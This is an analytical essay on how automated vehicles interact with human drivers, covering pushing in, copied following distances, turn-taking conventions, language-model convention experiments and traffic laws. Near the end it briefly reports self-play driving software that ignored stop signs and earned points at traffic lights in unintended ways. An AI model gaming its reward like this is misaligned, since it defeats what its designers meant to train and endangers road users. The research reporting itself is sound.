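Taking turns limits how much a person can gain by pushing in. A car in a queue can let one driver in from a side road and then close up before the next, as many people do. The second driver loses only a turn that wasn't theirs. Buckman's simulated junction can't test this, because a central computer enforced the order and no driver could push in. Wang and colleagues tested a related idea with real people, using a fair agent that cooperated less when it expected its partner to defect. This lowered the partner's score, but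 a car that stops cooperating in the middle of a merge may cause a crash.

Small delays could make pushing in unprofitable. Suppose it saves a driver 5 seconds if the car gives way, but costs them d extra seconds if the car has already closed the gap and they have to stop and wait for another. If the car closes the gap with probability f, pushing in doesn't pay when

f > 5 / (5 + d).

If closing the gap delays the other driver by an extra 5 seconds, the car must do it at least half the time, and if the delay is 15 seconds, at least a quarter of the time. If drivers instead feared a crash as bad as losing 100,000 seconds, closing the gap once in 20,000 times would be enough. A machine that rules out serious harm has to refuse to give way often, because each refusal is only a small setback for the other person.

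It would be a mistake for a machine to go further and delay people as punishment, for example by driving slowly in front of a driver who cut in earlier. Everyone behind would lose time too, and the software would sometimes punish a person who had misjudged a gap or was rushing to hospital. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tried punitive delays. Sagheb and colleagues' simulated car did slow people down, although not to punish them, and people gradually learned to get past it.

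Public authorities are better placed to punish people who repeatedly force automated cars to brake. A court can hear an explanation, and a fine doesn't endanger anybody. The fine can be small if offenders are likely to pay it. If pushing in is worth 20 cents to a driver, a 100-dollar fine deters them when the chance of paying is above one in 500, and a 10-dollar fine when it is above one in 50. The cameras on automated cars could make detection much more likely. None of the experiments above included an outside authority, so they can't show how people would respond to one.

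The operator would then be a witness with an interest in the case. It could report every driver who cut off one of its cars but leave out the pedestrians its cars cut off at a crossing. If authorities accept its recordings as evidence against people, they should also be able to demand the recordings that count against the operator.

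## Do people copy the machines around them?

Someone who pushes in front of a cautious car does it on purpose, but people may also change how they drive without noticing. If automated vehicles travel close together, human drivers near them might start to follow more closely too. Researchers have looked for this mostly in driving simulators, by measuring the gap people leave behind the vehicle ahead. There is fairly good evidence that people follow more closely for a while when machines nearby leave very short gaps. How often people copy machines in general is less clear, because several other changes look the same in the data.

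### Four explanations for a shorter headway

Suppose human drivers on a motorway keep an average headway of 2 seconds, and this falls to 1.8 seconds after automated vehicles arrive. At least four things could explain the drop.

| Explanation | What happened | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Drivers saw machines following closely and did the same | Change the machines' headways but keep the same vehicle in front of the driver |
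| Carry-over | People got used to a short headway while riding in an automated vehicle | Measure how they drive before and after a ride |
| Trust | Drivers follow an automated vehicle closely because they expect it to drive predictably | Change only whether the vehicle ahead looks automated |
| A different mix of vehicles | Drivers follow each kind of vehicle as they did before, but more often find themselves behind a kind that people follow closely | Compare headways behind the same kind of vehicle |

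Longer headways between machines might prevent copying and carry-over, but they wouldn't stop people from trusting the car ahead too much. If the only change is in the mix of human and machine drivers, people haven't picked up a bad habit.

Some researchers measure headway, which includes the length of one car, and others measure only the gap between vehicles. At 100 km/h the difference is about 0.2 seconds, so figures from different experiments aren't exactly comparable.

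### Driving beside a platoon

The best evidence of copying comes from a simulated motorway. In *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons* (Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2014), 30 people followed a car while the surrounding traffic included platoons of vehicles 0.3 seconds apart, platoons of vehicles 1.4 seconds apart, or no platoons. People followed more closely, both on average and at their closest, beside the 0.3-second platoons than beside the 1.4-second ones. They also spent more time less than 1 second behind the car ahead, the researchers' limit for safe following.

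Everyone was driving, so nobody had got used to a short headway as a passenger. In every condition they also had a car to follow that wasn't part of a platoon, so trust in automated vehicles and a different mix of vehicles are unlikely explanations. But the experiment can't show why people followed more closely. They may have been conforming to what others did, or a 30-metre gap may look bigger beside a row of 8-metre ones. Driving beside one kind of platoon had no effect on the next drive, so the influence seems to wear off quickly.

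An earlier experiment suggests that copying has a limit. Gouy, Diels and colleagues (2013), in *Do drivers reduce their headway to a lead vehicle*, compared the headways each of 42 participants felt safe with to those they actually kept. When participants drove beside platoons with 0.3-second headways, their own shortest headways came very close to the shortest they felt safe with, but didn't go below it, and they didn't adopt the platoons' headway.

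If people copy the machines around them, they should also leave longer gaps when the machines do. Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi (2022), in *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, tested 18 drivers among simulated automated cars that drove more slowly and left longer gaps than the simulated human drivers did. On the main highway, participants' average gap was 3.5 seconds among the automated cars and 3.0 among the human drivers, which is consistent with copying. But when participants started on a slip road, their average gap was shorter among the automated cars, at 1.3 seconds instead of 2.3, although the cars used the same cautious software. Nearly every participant's gaps differed significantly between the two kinds of traffic, but some people left longer gaps among the automated cars and others left shorter ones. Even these differences may have little to do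 with automation, since two drives by the same person through identical traffic could also differ.

*Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) describes another simulator experiment, in which the share of automated vehicles varied. Participants' median headway was 2.09 seconds when no other vehicle was automated, 1.70 seconds when half were and 1.35 seconds when all were. The automated cars looked the same as those with simulated human drivers, so participants weren't reacting to a label. The automated cars kept shorter headways, and participants may have been copying the gaps they saw. But the automated cars also reacted faster and kept strictly to the speed limit, and a driver may feel comfortable closer to a car that moves so steadily.

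### After riding in a platoon

Some people in a platoon will have to drive again when they leave it. In an earlier German simulator experiment, 19 people drove 12 kilometres, rode 33 kilometres in a car that automatically followed 0.3 seconds behind another, then drove another 12. Their average gap to the car ahead was 2.7 seconds before the ride and 2.1 seconds after it, and a few people went as low as 0.5 seconds. A comparison group of 22 people who drove the whole way showed no drop, but they used a similar simulator at another university, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The effect faded within about 10 kilometres, or six minutes at 100 km/h.

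In *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) cite that result and test whether the automated car's headway matters. They recruited 32 drivers and analysed data from 28. Each first drove behind another car on a simulated urban road with a 40 mph limit, then alternated between driving and letting the car drive itself. The automated car kept a headway of 0.5 seconds in one session and 1.5 seconds in the other.

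Drivers' average headway fell from 3.78 seconds before they used the automation to 2.7 seconds afterwards. It fell by 1.25 seconds when the automation had kept the shorter headway and by 0.9 seconds when it had kept the longer one. It also fell more if a car was still directly ahead when the driver took over.

Part of the overall drop may be practice, because the first drive always came before any automation and no comparison group drove manually throughout. In Reddy and colleagues' own experiment, people stopped more than 2 metres closer to the car ahead on their second and fourth drives than on their first. The difference between 1.25 and 0.9 seconds is better evidence of carry-over, because half the drivers had the short automated headway first and half had the long one first. That difference is 0.35 seconds, or about 6 metres at 40 mph, while the automated headways differed by a full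 second.

Eighty-four per cent of the drivers disagreed that the car had kept a safe distance at the 0.5-second headway, and 92 per cent said, correctly, that they hadn't kept the same distance when they drove themselves. But their answers about whether the automation had changed their driving didn't match the simulator data. Evidently a headway can influence people even if they think it is unsafe.

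Watching the road made no difference either. Half of the drivers did a touchscreen task while the car drove, and their headways fell about as much as those of drivers who were free to look around. But all of them saw the car ahead for a few seconds when taking over, which may have been enough to influence them. Louw and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep longer headways.

### Following a car that looks automated

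On real roads, people seem to follow automated cars slightly more closely than other cars. *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* (2022) compares recordings from Lyft's automated cars with an American government data set of ordinary traffic. Drivers left shorter gaps on average behind the automated cars, and those gaps varied less. Reddy and colleagues found that, in recordings by Waymo's cars, people kept 2.23 seconds behind an automated car and 2.38 seconds behind a human-driven one, a difference of about 2 metres at 50 km/h.

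Street recordings can't show whether people respond to how an automated car looks or to how it drives. Reddy and colleagues therefore varied the two separately in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Forty-seven people drove the same route up to four times, among vehicles that looked automated or ordinary and drove in an automated or a human style. In the automated style, vehicles kept strictly to the speed limit and left constant gaps. In the last part of the route, participants followed a car that varied only in appearance along a single-lane road, so any effect of driving style had to come from what they had seen earlier.

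The researchers then fitted a mathematical model of car-following to each drive. The model included the distance a driver leaves when stationary and the time gap they keep when moving. People stopped about 1.5 metres closer to a car that looked automated. The car's appearance had no significant effect on the time gap, and the driving style had no significant effect on either measure.

This is better evidence of trust than of copying, since the car ahead moved in the same way whatever it looked like. One version of the analysis also suggested that people who trusted automated vehicles more stopped even closer. In a field test that Reddy and colleagues describe, people who believed in the technology left a shorter gap behind a car they could tell was automated, and sceptics left a longer one. Neither group changed its gap when it couldn't tell that the car was automated.

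The Delft result is fairly weak. The effect on stopping distance only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers tested many effects at once. The experiment also provided little evidence about whether people copy short gaps, because both driving styles left the same average gap on the motorway at the start of the route. Vehicles driving in the automated style left gaps of 2 seconds, while those driving in the human style left gaps of 1, 2 and 3 seconds in turn.

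People can also drive better behind a smoothly driven car without trusting or copying it, because they have less reason to brake. Reddy and colleagues cite a field test in which speeds were 18.8 per cent less volatile behind a car driving like an automated one, although drivers couldn't tell the difference by looking. But Alhuraish and colleagues report that, in an earlier analysis of the same test, speeds varied more behind that car, so the benefit depends on how one measures it.

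### When more of the traffic is automated trucks

The time gap between a driver and the vehicle ahead can change even if the driver's behaviour doesn't. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 63 people drive on a simulated motorway where automated trucks made up 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the other traffic. (This is a different Chen from the one who simulated self-interested cars.) They measured the share of time people spent less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead.

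| Automated trucks as a share of traffic | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following time spent behind a truck | 7.8% | 15.9% | 25.5% | 47.6% |
| Following time at gaps under 1.5 s | 28.5% | 26.8% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| The same, behind cars only | 29.4% | 31.0% | 29.9% | 24.6% |
| The same, behind trucks only | 16.0% | 15.6% | 10.7% | 11.7% |

People seemed more careful as the machines multiplied because they were more often behind trucks, and drivers left more room behind trucks than behind cars at every level. Their behaviour behind each kind of vehicle didn't change significantly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the whole fall from 28.5 to 18.1 per cent came from the change in which vehicles people followed.

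The table supports a slightly weaker claim. If people had behaved behind each kind of vehicle as they did with 20 per cent trucks, the change in mix alone would have lowered the figure at 80 per cent trucks to about 23 per cent (0.476 × 16.0 + 0.524 × 29.4), which accounts for roughly half of the fall. The rest comes from somewhat fewer short gaps behind both cars and trucks at the highest level, which could be chance.

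The experiment is consistent with the evidence that people copy short headways, because its trucks kept long ones. Chen and colleagues set the trucks' headway to 3 seconds when platooning, ten times the headway in Gouy and colleagues' closest platoons. If people had copied these trucks, they would have left more room.

The simulation also cannot show that people are wary of trucks because they are automated. Every truck in it was automated, so drivers may have been keeping their distance from a large vehicle. On real roads, however, researchers have found that people follow light trucks and vans more closely than cars. Chen and colleagues suggest that a truck may seem larger in a virtual-reality headset.

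A rise in the automated share of vehicles, α, could still mislead anyone who measures people's average headway. Suppose people always keep 2.23 seconds behind automated cars and 2.38 behind human-driven ones, as in the Waymo recordings. If vehicles are in random order, the average is 2.38 − 0.15α, so it falls from 2.37 seconds at α = 0.1 to 2.25 at α = 0.9 even though nobody has changed how they drive.

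### Why a machine's gap is dangerous for a person

At 100 km/h a car travels 27.8 metres a second, so a gap of 0.3 seconds is about 8 metres. If the vehicle ahead brakes hard, a person who needs 1 second to react travels about 28 metres before starting to brake. If both vehicles then brake equally hard, they need the same distance to stop, so the driver behind avoids a crash only if the gap was at least

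g = v · t,

where v is the speed and t is the reaction time. For this person g is 28 metres. An automated vehicle that starts braking 0.1 seconds after a radio warning needs only about 3 metres, so 8 metres is enough.

With an 8-metre gap and both vehicles braking at 7 metres per second squared, the person would hit the vehicle ahead after about 1.7 seconds, travelling 25 km/h faster than it. If they took 1.5 seconds to react, they would be travelling about 38 km/h faster. Either collision could start a pile-up at motorway speed.

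No experiment found that people typically adopt such short gaps. Even after 33 kilometres at a 0.3-second gap, the German participants kept an average gap of 2.1 seconds, which leaves plenty of time to react. The danger comes from people who already follow closely or who respond more strongly than average. The few who drove with a 0.5-second gap after the ride were about 14 metres behind the car ahead, half the distance they would travel during a 1-second reaction.

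Greater trust in automated cars could be dangerous in another way. In crash records that Reddy and colleagues cite, the most common collision between an automated and a human-driven vehicle was a human driver rear-ending a stopped automated vehicle. Longer headways between automated vehicles would not prevent these collisions.

### What would it cost to keep gaps that are safe to copy?

One possible rule is that machines should behave in ways that would be safe if people copied them. Under this rule, a self-driving car would follow the car ahead at a distance that gives a person time to react, even though the machine doesn't need that much. The table shows how the size of the gap would affect the capacity of a fully automated lane at 100 km/h, if every car is 5 metres long.

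| Gap | Headway | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m (0.3 s) | 0.48 s | 7,500 |
| 20 m (0.72 s) | 0.90 s | 4,000 |
| 28 m (1 s) | 1.18 s | 3,050 |
| 42 m (1.5 s) | 1.68 s | 2,140 |

A lane of human drivers carries about 2,000 vehicles an hour. Automated cars could raise that by keeping headways of 0.9 seconds, but they would lose about half the gain if they left a gap that suits a person who reacts in 1 second, and nearly all of it if they left one that suits a person who needs 1.5 seconds.

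The drawback is much smaller in mixed traffic, where fewer automated cars directly follow another automated car. With vehicles in random order, lengthening the headway between automated cars from 0.9 to 1.18 seconds has the following effect.

| Automated share α | Capacity at 0.90 s | Capacity at 1.18 s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,010 | 2,007 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2,286 | 2,188 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 3,361 | 2,774 | 587 |
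| 1 | 4,000 | 3,051 | 949 |

With real automated cars, there may be less road capacity to lose, at least in slow traffic. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, fitted a car-following model to recorded trajectories and then simulated traffic with different shares of automated cars. A larger share reduced flow at low speeds and increased it at medium and high speeds. This suggests that slow-moving automated cars already leave more room than human drivers do, so the rule would matter mainly on faster roads.

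The safety benefit of the longer headways is less certain. In Louw and colleagues' experiment, people's own headways afterwards differed by about a third as much as the automated headways had. If the same fraction applied on a motorway, an extra 0.28 seconds between machines would add about 0.1 seconds, or 3 metres, to the headways of people who had just taken over. That might prevent some crashes among people who follow very closely, but it is a modest benefit in exchange for half of the capacity gain.

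Under a narrower rule, a platoon would keep long headways for the last few kilometres before an exit and short ones elsewhere, which could protect people who are about to drive themselves. Opening the gap only at the moment of handover probably isn't enough. In the German experiment, the car ahead pulled away before people took over, but they still followed it more closely than they had before the ride. None of these experiments tested whether several minutes at a longer automated headway would undo the effect.

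Reserving a lane for automated vehicles might keep drivers who only see the platoons from copying their short headways. Reddy and colleagues cite a simulator study in which people driving next to such a lane kept headways 0.058 seconds shorter than people one lane farther away, a difference of less than 2 metres at 100 km/h. Drivers may keep different headways in those two lanes even without automated vehicles nearby.

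Requiring automated vehicles to keep gaps that people can safely copy reduces road capacity least when most drivers are human, which is also when it protects the most people. When the automated share is 90% (α = 0.9), there are a ninth as many human drivers as at 10% (α = 0.1), but the rule reduces capacity by nearly 200 times as much. Operators and road authorities would therefore be most tempted to drop the rule when nearly all the vehicles around the remaining drivers were automated. In the simulator experiment that varied the automated share, people followed most closely when every other vehicle was automated.

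## What happens to human conventions when machines are the majority?

A convention works only while other people keep to it, whereas a driver can copy a nearby car's short following distance alone. On a street too narrow for two cars to pass, one driver may pull over today because they expect the other to do so tomorrow. Once most oncoming cars are automated, human drivers get less practice at giving way to each other, and the automated cars may use some other way to decide who pulls over.

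### Taking turns on a narrow road

Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested what automation does to this kind of turn-taking. They recruited 300 people online and paired them for ten rounds. Each person steered a toy-sized robot car over the internet, using its camera to see. The cars started at opposite ends of a single road, and a car that left the road to let the other pass lost three quarters of its speed. Drivers could earn up to $1.50 per round. They earned less the longer they took, and nothing if they crashed or hadn't finished within 30 seconds.

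This is a game of chicken. A driver gains b on a clear road and loses c by swerving. The table gives a driver's own payoff.

| | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Driver goes straight | 0 (crash) | b |
| Driver swerves | b − c | b − c |

Drivers who take turns average b − c/2 each, which is better than both swerving every time.

Some pairs had automatic steering, which swerved both cars off the road at the last moment. This changes the payoff when both drivers go straight from 0 to b − c*, where c* is the payoff lost to the delay from an automatic swerve. If c* is no larger than c, going straight is never worse than swerving, so neither driver has a selfish reason to give way.

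The new game isn't quite the prisoner's dilemma that Shirado and colleagues call it, because both drivers swerving is no better than both going straight. The drivers lose only the chance to take turns, which is better than automatic swerving only if c* is more than half of c. If b is 10 and c is 4, taking turns averages 8, while automatic swerving gives 7 if c* is 3 and 9 if c* is 1.

Other pairs had automatic braking, which stopped each car once at a fixed distance from the other and let the drivers decide who went first. Some pairs had both systems. In half of the pairs, drivers could also send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table gives the percentage of rounds that were part of a turn-taking sequence. Each condition had 15 pairs.

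| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both systems | 5.3% | 5.3% |

The difference between 24.7 and 32.0 per cent is only 11 rounds out of 150, so it could easily be chance. The result for automatic steering is much clearer, since nobody took turns in 300 rounds. Those drivers approached each other faster and seldom sent messages, and when they did, the cars had often passed each other before the message could arrive.

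They also earned more, averaging 65.4 cents a round when messages were available, compared with 55.8 cents for manual drivers. They even earned more than the pairs who took turns. The convention disappeared because the drivers no longer needed it, and they lost no money as a result. But they may have lost something else they valued, because players were more satisfied with partners who gave way to them, however much they earned.

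### Supporting a decision and replacing it

After automatic braking, the two cars still faced each other and one had to move aside, but the drivers had more time to decide whether to give way. Without messages, one driver gave way to the other in 48.6 per cent of rounds with automatic braking, compared with 34.6 per cent in manual driving. With automatic steering, drivers had nothing to decide, and the figure fell to 4.7 per cent.

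The change in payoffs explains much of this, but probably not all. When cars had both systems, they swerved automatically after stopping, and at a quarter of normal speed, which left drivers worse off than swerving by hand. Taking turns would have given drivers the highest payoff, but even when they could send messages, they did so in only 5.3 per cent of rounds. Shirado and colleagues suggest that drivers stop seeing the road as a shared problem once they know that the cars will avoid a head-on crash.

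The effect also lasted after the system was switched off. Shirado and colleagues had fifteen more pairs drive five rounds with automatic steering and then five without it, and told them about the change. After the switch, the pairs didn't give way significantly more often than the researchers would have expected with the steering still on, and they drove as fast and sent as few messages as before. By contrast, pairs who gained automatic steering halfway through changed their behaviour at once. Fifteen pairs and five rounds are too few to show how long the effect lasts, or to rule out a modest recovery. Still, people who haven't needed a convention may not resume it as soon as they need it again.

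The experiment didn't directly test a human minority, because both drivers in every pair had the same equipment and nobody met a fully automated car. But a driver who mostly meets machines that resolve every standoff by themselves has just as little reason to learn to take turns. A machine that stopped early and let the driver choose would give the driver some practice, though it would hold up traffic if the driver was waiting for the machine.

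### Who sets the convention?

If people and machines have different conventions, one side may have to adopt the other's. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how large a stubborn minority must be to change everyone else's behaviour. They put 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, two people saw a picture of a face, each typed a name for it, and both earned money if the names matched. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

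When the confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the group, on average only 6 per cent of the others were using the new name at the end. When they made up 25 to 31 per cent, most of the others adopted it. In one case, adding one confederate was enough to change the outcome.

The threshold can be well below half because people judge from a limited number of meetings. Suppose everyone uses whichever name they met more often in their last twelve meetings, which is close to the memory length that Centola and colleagues estimated for their participants. If 15 per cent of the group always use the new name, a person has a 0.07 per cent chance of meeting it at least seven times in twelve. If 25 per cent do, the chance is 1.4 per cent, about twenty times higher. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so a few chance switches can lead many more people to switch.

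The confederates won because they never changed and the others did. On the road, the software is the side that doesn't change, at least until its operator updates it. If the 25 per cent figure carried over, a fleet could overturn a human convention once one car in four was automated, long before people were a minority. Even if human drivers still made up more than a quarter of the traffic, they couldn't change the fleet's behaviour just by example, however stubborn they were. They would have to persuade the operator or the government.

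The 25 per cent threshold may not carry over, though. Centola and colleagues don't expect it to be universal. Their groups also had little reason to care which name they adopted, whereas a convention about who goes first can favour one side.

AI agents can be easier or harder to influence than people, depending on the model. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a language model play a similar naming game, in which each agent remembered its last five meetings. Groups of 24 settled on a shared name without central direction. Some names won more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start. To overturn an established name, agents committed to a different name had to make up from 2 to 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and the name. One model's groups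 abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents.

More recent models can also give way to a minority. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six committed agents in a group of 24 overturned a convention within 162 meetings, or about 13 per agent. None of these groups included people, but if the results carry over, a human minority might easily change a convention that the machines hold weakly, while even a human majority might fail to change one that the machines favour strongly.

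Machines that adapt to each other may still end up with the same convention everywhere. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) discusses later simulations in which all sufficiently large populations of one model that reached agreement settled on the same word. The minimum size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. The paper argues that such a regularity isn't a norm, because populations that start in the same conditions never arrive at a different one. If driving software behaved like this, a large fleet might bring one convention to every city, including those where people had always done things differently.

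### When people and AI agents must agree

People and language models can also fail to form conventions together. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that pairs of people developed shared ways of describing things, and so did pairs of language models, but mixed pairs didn't. Prompting the model to write more like a person made its messages about as long as a person's, but the mixed pairs still shared fewer words and were less accurate.

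Larger groups did better, though not at every mix of people and AI agents. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Lin Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 describe the same abstract shape for 40 rounds, with a new random partner each round. They then measured how similar the final descriptions were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

| Share of AI agents | Agreement at the end |
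|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

When agents made up 12.5 per cent of the group, they seemed to adapt to the people. From 33.3 per cent upwards, people moved towards the agents' descriptions more than the reverse. Groups led by people tended to see something like a sitting rabbit, while those led by agents listed triangles and squares. At 75 per cent, people reached agreement about as well as before but were less happy with the agreed description.

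This is the closest experiment to a human minority facing a machine convention, but the exact shares are only a rough guide. The 12.5 per cent condition had only three agents, which means a single group. With a weaker model, agreement at 33.3 per cent was 0.73 instead of 0.53, so the dip depends on which agents take part.

What happens to conventions also depends on how the agents behave. When the researchers told the agents to stick to their own wording, agreement fell by another 9.6 per cent and the agents had more influence over the ideas in the final description. When told to adopt more of their partners' wording, the agents had less influence and agreement didn't fall significantly. At least in this game, agents could leave more of the convention to people without making agreement significantly harder to reach.

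### How often people and machines meet

Suppose that two road users meet at random. The chance that the first is a person and the second a machine is (1 − α)α, and the reverse order is just as likely. Encounters between a person and a machine therefore make up

2α(1 − α)

of all encounters, which, as noted earlier, is highest when α is one half. But for a given human driver, the first road user is already known to be a person, so the chance that the next encounter is with a machine is simply α. This keeps rising until the last driver has gone.

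| Automated share α | Mixed encounters, as a share of all | Chance that a driver's next encounter is with a machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 48% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 90% |

As the share of machines, α, rises from 0.5 to 0.9, encounters between people and machines fall by almost two thirds, so a city might record far fewer conflicts between them. But each remaining human driver would meet machines nearly twice as often as before.

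Lyu and colleagues point out that these figures also depend on clustering. If half the vehicles in a lane are automated, and groups of ten machines alternate with groups of ten human drivers, only 10 per cent of neighbouring pairs are mixed, compared with 50 per cent if the order were random. Clustering gives people more practice with each other, but a driver who has to deal with machines, for example when joining from a slip road, may face ten in a row.

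### Does friction peak at 5 per cent or at 50?

In *The 50% Problem* (2025), an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, Andrew Miller expects the most trouble when automated vehicles make up 45 to 55 per cent of traffic. Below 30 per cent, he argues, human habits still dominate and the machines have to adapt. Well above half, the machines can coordinate with each other and set new rules. In between, neither human nor machine habits prevail, and partly automated cars make things worse by handing control back to their drivers in the hardest situations.

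Salim Furth disagrees in *The 5% problem*, a reply on the website Market Urbanism. Furth argues that the peak should be fairly flat, because 40 per cent and 60 per cent automation produce much the same encounters. Furth also expects it to come early, while many people still don't know how to deal with the machines, and compares these people to drivers who rarely see a bicycle and may pass it dangerously or crawl along behind it, whereas drivers in the Netherlands know what to do. Furth guesses that the worst point might be at about 5 per cent, and offers to bet a beer that collisions between people and automated vehicles in a given area will peak before automation reaches 25 per cent.

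The arithmetic supports Furth on the shape of the peak. At 30 per cent automation (α = 0.3), mixed encounters are 42 per cent of the total, compared with 50 per cent at the peak. If 50 per cent automation is a crisis, it's hard to see how just under 30 per cent could be calm, unless each mixed encounter is much more likely to go wrong at 50 per cent automation.

The timing depends on how fast people learn. Total friction is the number of mixed encounters multiplied by q, the chance that one goes badly. If q never changes, friction peaks at one half, as Miller expects. Suppose instead that q falls by a constant proportion with each extra point of automated share, so that q is proportional to e^(−kα). The peak then comes where

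k = (1 − 2α) / (α(1 − α)).

A peak at 25 per cent requires a k of about 2.7, so that q has roughly halved by the time a quarter of the vehicles are automated. A peak at 5 per cent requires a k of about 19, so that q has fallen by about 60 per cent by the time one vehicle in twenty is automated. Furth's bet is therefore much more likely to be right than the figure in the reply's title.

People could plausibly learn that fast. At α = 0.05, a driver who deals closely with 200 vehicles a day would meet ten machines daily, or 300 a month. If the automated share took several years to get that high, most regular drivers would have had plenty of practice by then. Furth also expects machines to be easier to learn than people because they behave more uniformly.

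Miller's best response is that there are many kinds of machine. Different makes behave differently, and one car may have both a relaxed and an assertive setting, with no way for other drivers to see which is on. An operator can also change the software overnight, as Waymo did when it made its cars more assertive, and drivers then have to learn again. Some of what they learn, such as how to push in front of a cautious car, may create friction. In Lin Chen and colleagues' experiment, agreement was weakest when a third of the group were AI agents, which fits neither a peak in friction at 5 per cent nor one at exactly half.

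A peak before one half seems most likely, but there's little evidence for anything more precise. Furth calls the 5 per cent scenario "vibes numbers", and Miller's thresholds don't come from data either. A later note in Changing Lanes estimates that Waymo provides about a hundredth of 1 per cent of American car trips, so either prediction could be tested soon only in particular neighbourhoods.

Both also refer to total friction. For a single driver, friction is proportional to α · q, which peaks later. If people learn just fast enough for total friction to peak at an automated share of 25 per cent, friction for each remaining driver peaks at 37.5 per cent. If people stop learning, friction for each driver keeps growing with the automated share.

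Miller's policy suggestions are to hurry through the middle period, keep the automated share below half, or separate people from machines. A cap just below half would achieve very little, since a 40 per cent share produces 96 per cent as many mixed encounters as a 50 per cent share.

### Different laws for people and machines

A government could give people and machines different rules instead of waiting for a common convention. Kraicer, Haddad and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Hybrid Traffic Laws for Mixed Flow*, propose separate traffic laws because automated vehicles can obey complicated rules that change from minute to minute. They don't assume the machines drive better than competent people.

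Kraicer and colleagues give the example of a two-lane road that narrows to one. For the last 500 metres before the merge, only buses and automated vehicles with enough passengers may use the left lane. Every minute, a computer measures the speed in that lane and raises or lowers the required number of passengers by one. Human drivers can't use the lane, because the researchers assume that too many would cheat on the number of passengers.

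In simulations, this did much better on average than a lane reserved for buses. In the lightest traffic tested, the average delay per passenger fell from 622 seconds to 73 when 10 per cent of vehicles were automated, and to 336 when 90 per cent were. Human drivers benefited less reliably. The table shows how many seconds each one lost on the road, not counting the wait to enter it.

| Traffic | No automated vehicles | 10% automated | 50% automated | 90% automated |
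|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 143 | 58 | 121 | 137 |
| Medium | 193 | 182 | 212 | 220 |
| Heaviest | 193 | 174 | 194 | 201 |

When few vehicles were automated, human drivers gained because the automated vehicles moved into a lane that had been nearly empty. When most were automated, the benefit almost disappeared in light traffic and became a loss in heavier traffic. Automated vehicles lost less time than human drivers, whatever their share of the traffic.

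The case for excluding human drivers is weaker than these averages suggest. If everyone obeyed a rule that cars need at least three people aboard to use the lane, the average delay in the lightest traffic would be 75 seconds even without automated vehicles, about as good as the machine-only rule at its best. The machine-only rule would keep out a person driving three friends because other drivers might lie about how many people are in their cars. Cameras that could count passengers reliably would remove the reason for treating human drivers differently.

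The gains were also much smaller on a more realistic road that narrowed from five lanes to three. The average delay there fell from 1,153 seconds to 1,027 with 10 per cent automation and to 1,132 with 90 per cent. When Kraicer and colleagues added a nearby junction, having no restricted lane worked best.

Separate rules have another drawback, which the simulation leaves out. Drivers learn many conventions by watching others, but watching machines that follow a different and constantly changing rule can't teach them when a lane is open to them. Separate rules needn't favour machines, though. A government could use them to require automated vehicles to let people merge, or to take turns with them, without imposing a precise rule on human drivers.

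### Training machines to follow human conventions

Developers can also train automated vehicles to follow existing human conventions. This takes some effort because a common way to train driving software is self-play, in which copies of a program drive among each other in simulation and learn from the results. The copies become good at dealing with one another, but their conventions may not match those of other drivers.

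*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) showed the problem with ten agents on a simple grid of roads. Agents from some training runs kept to one side of the road, and agents from other runs kept to the opposite side. Each group did well by itself but badly with the other. Lerer and Peysakhovich solved this by also rewarding agents during training for matching a few recorded choices of the group they were about to join. The records were too few to teach an agent to drive, but enough to show it which convention to learn.

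Driving software doesn't automatically learn to stop at red lights or stop signs. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained software by self-play on a detailed map of a real city. The training gave it no incentive to stop at stop signs, and at traffic lights it earned points in ways the designers hadn't intended.

A small amount of human driving data can help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave their software one point for reaching its destination and took one away for crashing or leaving the road. It then practised for the equivalent of about 60 years. They trained a second version with a penalty for driving differently from a model of human drivers built from 30 minutes of recordings.

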